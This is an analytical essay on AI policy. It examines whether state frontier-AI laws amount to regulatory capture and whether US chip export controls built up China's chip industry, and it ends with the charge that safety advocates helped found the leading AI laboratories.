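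The dispute resumed in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that he had heard Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks then repeated his accusation of regulatory capture and warned that an AI agency, like the department that issues American driving licences, would create long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

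Amodei replied on X that people in Silicon Valley too readily equate regulation with capture. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", such as testing the most capable models more strictly than less capable ones. But he accepted that AI tends to concentrate power. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blamed this on scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers spend more resources building them. If he is right, a few companies would probably dominate even without regulation, so critics can't attribute all of their dominance to the rules.

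### How compliance costs vary with size

The economic argument that AI rules protect the largest firms rests on fixed costs. A company may need the same few lawyers and engineers to write a safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If complying with a rule cost every developer $6 million a year, for example, developers with less revenue would spend a larger share of it on compliance.

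| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1% | 1% |
| $60 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the smallest developer pays 2,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. That could easily determine whether the smallest survives, but the cost would hardly affect the largest, whose revenue is close to the annual rate of $65 billion that Kahn reports for Anthropic. Exempting developers with revenue below $500 million removes the burden from the smallest, but a developer with $600 million still pays 100 times as large a share as the largest, and it may be the largest developer's most serious challenger. A company approaching the threshold would also have some reason to stay below it.

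Many costs aren't fixed, however. If a regulator holds back only the most capable models for testing, and the delay costs the largest developer one per cent of its revenue, it loses $600 million, a hundred times what it spends on paperwork. Its rivals lose nothing and gain time to catch up. Amodei has this sort of rule in mind when he says that his proposals hurt frontier companies. Sacks's queue would have the opposite effect if every developer had to wait in it, since a start-up with six months of cash would run out of money during a six-month delay.

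Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet counts as small under a revenue test, even though it could easily afford $6 million.

Kahn defends regulation by pointing to restaurants, which must follow food and labour rules that large chains probably find easier to meet. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that compliance costs needn't eliminate competition, but opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model. A city that loses fifty restaurants still has plenty of competition, but a market with only five or six serious developers may not if it loses some of them.

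### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three laws use the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Developer | Main duties |
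|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations, any revenue | None as a frontier developer |
| Model above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | A short public report on each new model; reports of serious safety incidents; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | All of these, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; in New York, registration and a share of the regulator's costs; in Illinois, yearly independent audits |

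The duties in the middle row come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the text of the law, and from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Californian duties contradict Amodei's statement on X that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below the revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. California also forbids frontier developers of any size from retaliating against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger.

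In practice, the smaller developers' duties are light. Their report only has to include facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, most of which a company would publish anyway. They must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states can fine only large developers for breaking these rules. Although Amodei was wrong about the law's wording, he was roughly right that the burden falls on large developers.

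Very small companies are unlikely to train such a model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (again, round figures for illustration), 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A start-up also does not seem to become a frontier developer by adapting someone else's model. Computing used in the original training counts towards the model's total, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing that the company itself has used or intends to use.

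The fines for large developers are small too. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, which would be the classic entry barrier in Stigler's theory. New York does forbid large developers to operate frontier models there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

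Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) goes further. It is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. Audit fees probably rise more slowly than revenue, so they are likely to take the largest share of revenue from developers just above the threshold.

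### Thresholds and indirect duties

Critics of these laws can answer that the exemptions may not last. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. But California's statute requires the department to keep the main category aimed at "well-resourced" developers, so any extension to start-ups would need new legislation.

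A fixed threshold can also cover more companies over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful when the firm wrote. As chips improve, the $140 million training run will get cheaper, and smaller companies will cross the compute threshold. The revenue threshold will still exempt many of them from the expensive duties, though it isn't adjusted for inflation or the industry's growth.

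New York's threshold has moved in smaller firms' favour. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original law defined a large developer by computing, and that an amendment replaced that definition with the $500 million revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, three months after she signed the original. One amendment can't establish a trend, but it shows that a threshold may move either way.

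Duties can also reach exempt firms through contracts. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, warn businesses not covered by the law that it may still affect them through vendor diligence, the checks customers make before buying. A bank that has seen one supplier's safety framework may ask every supplier for something similar. A start-up with no legal duty to write a framework would then have to pay to produce one or lose the contract.

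Restricting open-weight models, which are downloadable, could also protect the largest firms, because many small companies build on these models instead of training their own. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* lists restrictions on open source as the first pillar of Amodei's policy proposals. It compares this to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. In July 2026 Amodei replied to such criticism that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But he has endorsed testing open models as they approach the frontier. If a test stopped a developer from releasing a model, every start-up planning to use it would lose out, however small its revenue. The same test might also prevent a serious attack,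 since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence of whether a technology law can favour large firms comes from privacy law. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies, such as advertising and analytics suppliers, that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date.

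One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of that increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

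These findings support the capture charge in one important respect, because a law meant to restrain companies that exploit personal data temporarily strengthened the relative position of the two best known for it. Compliance costs may be one reason, but a website unsure what the law requires may also keep a supplier whose lawyers it trusts and drop one it has never heard of. A revenue exemption for the supplier wouldn't fully solve that problem, because the website would still worry about its own liability.

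Concentration fell back within months, perhaps because websites learned what regulators would tolerate, so the study is harder to use as a general warning about regulation. The sudden drop in May is also easier to attribute to the law than the later recovery, because nobody observed what the market would have looked like by December without the law. The GDPR reaches almost every business that handles Europeans' data, whereas the American state laws apply to a few developers. The study shows that a rule can shift business towards large firms, but it gives little indication of how much these AI laws would do so.

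### Two kinds of capture and the lobbying record

Companies can capture regulation by making it burdensome for rivals or weak for themselves. Sacks fears that large developers will win strict rules that only they can afford. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting by industry came up in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Seventeen opinions can't show how common capture is, but they help explain why both sides of the debate accuse each other of it.

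Companies' lobbying should differ depending on whether large developers want to exclude rivals or mainly want weak rules. A dominant developer that wants to exclude rivals should support expensive requirements, resist exemptions for small firms and favour limits on open-weight models. Its smaller competitors should oppose all of this. If large developers mainly want weak rules, they should fight binding duties, audits and heavy fines, and ask the federal government to block state laws without replacing them. They would have no reason to object to exemptions for start-ups, which would not add to their own obligations.

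OpenAI's early lobbying in Europe fits the second pattern better. Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) published a paper that the company had given officials in 2022. The paper argued that GPT-3, a general-purpose model, was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. A high-risk label would have brought heavy obligations for OpenAI and for any smaller company offering a similar model, so a developer looking for an entry barrier might have welcomed it. Altman's proposal of licences in Washington in spring 2023 looks more like an attempt to create such a barrier, although a licence that spared small firms would have done little to keep them out.

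American companies' positions in 2025 mostly count against the claim that AI rules protect the largest firms. In March OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, and it was also the only major laboratory to back SB 53, as Nolan reports. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI put legal pressure on some of the bill's supporters. If a law like SB 53 mainly protected the largest developers, more of them should have wanted it. Most of the industry had also opposed its predecessor, the safety bill SB 1047, in a larger fight.

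New York's law became milder before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. According to Morrison Foerster, the maximum fines also fell by nine-tenths: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when the governor signed the negotiated bill in December 2025. Because the fines apply only to large developers, lowering them helps nobody else. Capture by weakening would produce this outcome, but so would an ordinary compromise between a governor and a legislature, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

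The July 2026 letter on open-weight models fits less well with the theory that closed developers want to shut out open ones. Microsoft organised it, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, with OpenAI joining later. Google and Meta also signed. The signatories urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models after Kimi K3, a Chinese one, came close to American frontier performance at much lower cost. Such releases undercut the closed models that OpenAI and Google earn money from, so the theory implies that both should welcome restrictions. Anthropic refused to sign, which is consistent with the theory but equally consistent with a sincere worry about misuse.

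Anthropic remains Sacks's strongest example, and the best version of his argument concerns other large laboratories more than start-ups. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently. A law that makes everyone publish and report consistently costs little for a company with a large safety staff and more for a rival without one. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. But a safety standard is supposed to raise a careless company's costs, and if the rival had been saving money by skipping tests, the extra spending makes the public safer. A rule is exclusionary if it raises rivals' costs without a comparable gain in safety.

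The claim depends mainly on whether a given rule raises rivals' costs more than the incumbent's. Slowing every developer would preserve the leader's position, but slowing only the best models would hold the leader back while others catch up. Illinois's audits will spare start-ups but may still disadvantage a $600 million challenger; how much depends on what auditors charge. A test for open-weight models near the frontier looks most likely to favour incumbents. A closed developer can recover the cost of a test by selling access to its model, while a company that gives its weights away has less revenue to pay for one. Customers who can't get the open model may also buy the closed one instead. Even then, the test backfires only if the concentration it causes adds more danger than the test removes by keeping a hazardous model off the internet.

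## The claim that export controls built up China's chip industry

American export controls limit the chips and chipmaking machines that China can buy, so that Chinese developers have less computing power for AI. Critics say the controls gave China's own chipmakers a captive market and a reason to hurry. If they are right, the United States has helped its main rival learn to do without American technology.

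### Chips, and the machines that make them

The United States announced its first package of chip export controls on 7 October 2022. A later Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), describes controls on both advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. The two kinds of control affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways. If Alibaba can't buy an Nvidia chip, it has more reason to buy one from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But Huawei has fewer and worse chips to sell if its manufacturer can't buy the best machines.

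The United States banned sales to China of finished chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, according to McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for some of these too, and in August it granted them in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). That December President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there.

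The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use.

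Few of the chips reached mainland China. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries even though Washington had licensed more buyers. The first deliveries under Beijing's import licences came in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) notes that companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

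On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. The company gave no reason for stopping.

Washington never relaxed the equipment controls in the same way. It issued a separate equipment rule in October 2023 (National Law Review, 2023) and revised the controls again in December 2024, when it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese companies also can't legally hire TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to make advanced AI chips for them. McGuire thinks these rules have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from advancing beyond the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used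 for the A100.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so much of the rented capacity may still be in use in early December.

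### Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has argued forcefully that export controls backfired. In Taipei in May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent since Joe Biden became president. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying that export control gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. On 6 October 2025, according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (2025), he put the share at zero.

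Huang gave his fullest account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026. He argued that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, and that these sales give Huawei the scale to build a business and a community of programmers around its products. Manufacturers also spoil fewer chips as they make more of them, and programmers who have no alternative to Huawei's chips find and fix the faults in its software. Huang pointed out that Huawei had just had a record year and that several other Chinese chip companies had gone public. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips.

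Huang doesn't think the weakness of these chips matters very much. China has plenty of energy and empty data centres with power already connected, so it can link more chips together and ignore the cost of the extra electricity. He considers China's 7-nanometre chips roughly equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper chips, which developers used to train most of today's models. He also thinks a shortage of computing power has pushed Chinese researchers to find cleverer algorithms.

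In the longer term, he worries about software. He estimates that half the world's AI researchers are in China, and they give many of their models away. He argues that if they design those models for Huawei's chips, the models will run best on Chinese hardware, and American companies will lose the markets in India, Africa and the Middle East too.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that does not sell chips, agrees with much of this. In May 2026 it argued that another bill to tighten the controls would only strengthen China's commitment to making its own semiconductors. Its best evidence is the growth of China's domestic suppliers of chipmaking equipment. They had less than 15 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to figures the group cites from the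 Center for Strategic and International Studies. In December 2025 the Chinese government also began to require factories seeking approval for new capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

These figures support the argument better than Nvidia's market share does. An export ban alone could eliminate Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, even if Chinese companies made no additional chips. China's equipment imports also reached a record $51.1 billion, so domestic suppliers were taking a larger share of a growing market and must have sold more. The record imports also show that China still depends heavily on foreign machines, though it now buys fewer from the United States and more from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore.

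The Internet Governance Project also cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese targets. A supporter of the controls could accept these losses in exchange for slowing China down, unless the lost revenue cut American research enough to shrink the American lead.

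Economists also can't tell from stock-market losses whether Chinese firms became more inventive. They would have to compare firms that lost access to American technology with similar firms that didn't, before and after the controls. They could count patents and research spending, but Beijing tends to subsidise the companies that Washington restricts. A rise among those companies could come from the subsidies, which Beijing might have paid even without the controls.

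### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

McGuire wrote his analysis in response to the H200 decision, which he thought was based partly on the mistaken belief that Huawei was catching up. He multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the chips' advertised performance. For Huawei he used a median case, which was at the high end of public estimates for 2025, and a high case with twice as many chips.

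| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its output doubles, because Nvidia is making more chips and improving them much faster. McGuire calculates that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best when he wrote, and will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. According to Huawei's published plans, the chips it intended to release in 2026 have less raw processing power than the Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025.

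Huang's claim of "millions" of chips contradicts these estimates. He was talking about 2025, Huawei's record year, for which McGuire's high estimate is only 800,000. Even two million, the least that "millions" can mean, would be two and a half times as many, and Huang gave no source for his number. The two men also disagree about how well each chip performs. McGuire relies on advertised performance, which probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, since researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200. McGuire also leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, but he omits Google's chips too, and Google makes far more of them. A stronger objection is that Nvidia's worldwide output is a poor measure of what China needs. Huang told the podcast that China already had more computing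 power than dangerous models require, which could be true even if Huawei's output is falling as a percentage of Nvidia's.

Some of Huawei's chips rely on foreign manufacturing. TSMC made nearly three million of their processor dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, and McGuire suspects that few or none of the recent Ascend chips came from China's SMIC. He also cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. If that is right, the controls on components were limiting Huawei's output while the ban on Nvidia's chips was increasing demand for it.

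### Adding up China's computing power

McGuire describes the aim of the controls as hindering China's ability to develop and run AI at scale. For that aim, the thing to measure is the computing power China gains each year from every source:

China's computing power = legal imports + smuggled or rented capacity + domestic output

In a hypothetical case, China would gain 100 units of computing power a year without controls, 95 from imports and 5 from its own factories. Controls stop the legal imports, domestic output quadruples to 20, and smuggling and renting supply another 15. Chinese chipmakers are selling four times as much and have no legal foreign competition at home, but the country gains only 35 units instead of 100. A government that wanted China to have less computing power would call this policy a success, at least for that year, even though Nvidia's shareholders would call it a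 disaster.

Whether the controls eventually raise the total depends on how fast domestic output grows. The next table starts from McGuire's figures for Huawei's output, but its other assumptions favour Huang. It assumes that Huawei matches McGuire's high case for 2026 and 2027 and then doubles its output every year, and that none of this output would exist without the controls. Each Huawei chip counts as half an H200, because Huang said on the podcast that China makes up for weaker chips by using twice as many. Without the controls, Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, as in McGuire's hypothetical, and sales would then grow by 50 per cent a year. Figures are in millions of H200s or their equivalent and exclude smuggled and rented chips.

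| Year | Gained from Huawei | Lost from Nvidia | Effect of the controls that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2027 | 2.0 | 4.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 2028 | 4.0 | 6.8 | −2.8 | −7.3 |
| 2029 | 8.0 | 10.1 | −2.1 | −9.4 |
| 2030 | 16.0 | 15.2 | +0.8 | −8.6 |
| 2031 | 32.0 | 22.8 | +9.2 | +0.7 |

On these assumptions, China adds more computing power each year from 2030 than it would have without the controls, and by the end of 2031 its total is higher too. If half of Huawei's output would have existed anyway, the yearly effect doesn't turn positive until 2033. Even for the 2030 date, Huawei would have to make 32 million chips that year, about three times as many as McGuire expects from Nvidia in 2027. The reversal comes sooner if Huang is right that Huawei shipped millions of chips in 2025. If it shipped two million that year and the number doubled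 annually, the yearly effect would turn positive in 2028.

The table also supports McGuire's claim that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Even in the high case, Huawei's output does not pass three million H200-equivalents until 2028.

McGuire's own assumptions lead to no such reversal. Without controls, Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's newest chips, not several million more of an old model. Three million H200s equal about 9 per cent of the computing power he expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. China probably bought a larger share than that before 2022, when it supplied 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If China would otherwise buy 9 per cent each year, the controls would deprive it of that share annually, while Huawei supplied the equivalent of 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The loss would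 grow for as long as Huawei kept falling behind.

Whether today's controls increase China's computing power therefore depends on the alternative. Huang said that the United States should always have the best chips and have them first, which implies selling China older ones. Compared with that policy, the controls might give China more computing power by about 2030, but if the alternative is free trade in the newest chips, they almost certainly give it less until well after that.

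Rented capacity makes the calculation harder for both sides. By March 2026, ByteDance was working with a company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s, according to a Reuters report that the Internet Governance Project cites. The B200 is newer than the H200, and 36,000 is more than three times the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies each received at home. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule on remote access might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. That is only a rough guide to how much Chinese companies rent, but it is far more than the $2.4 billion of Hopper products that Nvidia sold to China in a quarter.

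If Chinese companies have been renting on this scale, the earlier controls reduced their computing power by less than the export figures suggest. The controls would also have sent less business to Huawei, because a company that can rent Nvidia's chips in Malaysia doesn't need to buy Huawei's.

Prices suggest that Huawei has not filled the gap. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than six million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if two Huawei chips were as good as one H200 and easy to get.

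### What China would have done anyway

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the first package of export controls in October 2022. The government set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan named chips as a priority. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Analysts found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC inside a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, three months before the controls. Critics can't fairly credit the controls with all of China's progress since.

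Proponents of the claim can argue that the controls sped up the growth of China's chip industry. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, an increase of 47 per cent. Its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion, compared with the roughly 300 billion that another 47 per cent increase would have produced. By this crude measure, the extra effort after 2022 was modest. But two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a trend, and the United States had already put Huawei on a trade blacklist by the time of the second, so part of the earlier growth may also have been a response to American policy.

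Beijing has also kept Nvidia's chips out of China. Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China* attributes the company's fall to zero to both governments, and Ma notes reports that Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Washington had approved the sale of H200s, so it can't be the only reason 600,000 of them stayed in Hong Kong. If an H200 is worth two Huawei chips, those 600,000 equal 1.2 million Huawei chips, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026 in McGuire's median case.

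McGuire thought China's refusal of Nvidia's weaker chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. But when Washington offered a much better chip, Beijing still admitted only small numbers, which counts against his view, although Beijing may have been holding out for something even newer. Reports relayed by CNA suggest a more deliberate policy, in which officials let companies buy some H200s to train models but wanted them to run those models on Chinese processors. This would protect Huawei's sales for running models, which its chips do best, and still let developers use Nvidia's chips for training, where they need them most.

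Critics of the controls can reasonably answer that Beijing became wary of American chips because Washington had shown it could cut them off. If they are right, part of Beijing's reluctance is an effect of the controls, and lifting them now wouldn't bring back the old market. The Internet Governance Project argues more generally that a country that uses its customers' dependence as a weapon gives them a reason to become less dependent. But Beijing had been funding self-sufficiency since 2014, and it might have started to favour Huawei even without the controls, once the company's chips were good enough. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour from China under the controls, and nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

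Chinese companies are still ordering American products. CNA cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The cards are a less powerful product that the controls allow.

### What the two sides disagree about

People who call the controls a failure often measure different outcomes from people who call them a success. The growth of domestic output is the least disputed, since even McGuire's median case has Huawei making five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025. He and Huang disagree about how many chips Huawei already makes and how good they are, and neither has estimated how many Huawei would have made without the controls. McGuire has the stronger argument about total computing power for the next few years. On the podcast, Huang mostly replied that China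 already has enough computing power, which would make the controls futile but wouldn't show that they have backfired.

Huang's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that a lead of even a few months over Chinese models lets American companies find and repair flaws in their software, as Anthropic's partners could do with Mythos, before Chinese developers have a model that could exploit them. Huang answered that better algorithms have contributed more to AI than better hardware. The near-frontier performance of China's Kimi K3 in July 2026 partly supports this view. But DeepSeek itself has repeatedly named computing power as its greatest constraint, and American laboratories can use any method that a Chinese laboratory publishes, with far more chips. Scarcity could make Chinese researchers more efficient and still leave them further behind than they would have been with more chips.

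Huang's argument is strongest, and hardest to check, on long-run dependence. He expects the controls to create a rival set of chips and software that spreads around the world. Patel objected that developers can evidently switch, since Anthropic's models already run on Google's and Amazon's chips. He added that selling iPhones and Teslas to China did not stop Chinese companies from making competing products. Huang replied that changing chips takes far more work than changing cars. He is probably right about a small company that uses whatever works without modification, but less likely to be right about a laboratory with hundreds of engineers.

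McGuire forecasts the opposite for the same foreign markets. He found no evidence of any Chinese-owned data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips, and he thinks the chip shortage in China is the reason. Selling China more chips would, in his view, free it to build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies. Huang's point about cheap energy is also much weaker outside China, because a customer in Malaysia or Kenya has to pay for the electricity and can choose between many Huawei chips and a few of Nvidia's newest.

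## The charge that safety advocates started the race by founding and funding laboratories

Huang accuses Washington of creating the competitor it feared. Critics make a similar accusation against the AI safety community, saying that people who feared a race to AGI founded, funded or inspired the companies now competing in it.

Sam Altman made the most provocative version of this charge in February 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AGI could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman knew about that decision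 first-hand, but he also had reason to exaggerate, because he was responding to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming him for humanity's likely extinction.

Oliver Habryka made the charge from inside the community. His organisation, Lightcone, ran a Berkeley office for people working on existential risk, and in January 2023 he told its users why he was closing it, in messages reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). He thought that the ideas of alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), effective altruists and the rationalist community around Yudkowsky had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have preferred a world without any of the three, though he felt "quite uncertain" about it. He also distrusted his own reasons, because he disliked how professional his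 social circle had become and knew that people in that position often invent arguments for the old ways. His decision to close an office that 500 or 600 people had used suggests that he was sincere.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023), a blogger whom many rationalists read, blamed OpenAI for the race. He recalled that alignment people in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid one. DeepMind was ahead, so they planned to let it go slowly and get everything right. Then Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 and "murdered that plan". Alexander compared OpenAI's later promises of caution to an oil company's promise to become environmentalist once climate change gets serious.

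The fullest version came in 2026 from Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and now does theoretical alignment research. The opening post of his series *What just happened?* deals mostly with money, recruitment and the founding of OpenAI. The next deals mostly with work by alignment researchers that made AI more capable, which is a separate charge. Ngo argues that the safety community planned to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and mostly did the reverse, while some of its members became powerful. He takes no strong position on whether AI will turn out well. He accuses the community only of defeating its own plan, so a reader could agree with him and still think the danger is lower than it would otherwise have been.

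### Who introduced and paid whom

Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel co-hosted with Yudkowsky's institute. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which draws on an interview with Thiel, says the endorsement "meant a lot" because Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before. But Mallaby also reports that Luke Nosek, not Thiel, drove the first investment by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, remembers Yudkowsky saying that he and Hassabis were already starting an ambitious company. If that is right, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money but didn't give its founders the idea.

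Hassabis said his plan for safety was to slow down as superintelligence approached. The best course then, he said, might be to stop improving the systems and analyse them in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. Alexander has speculated that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one careful company so that nobody would need to hurry.

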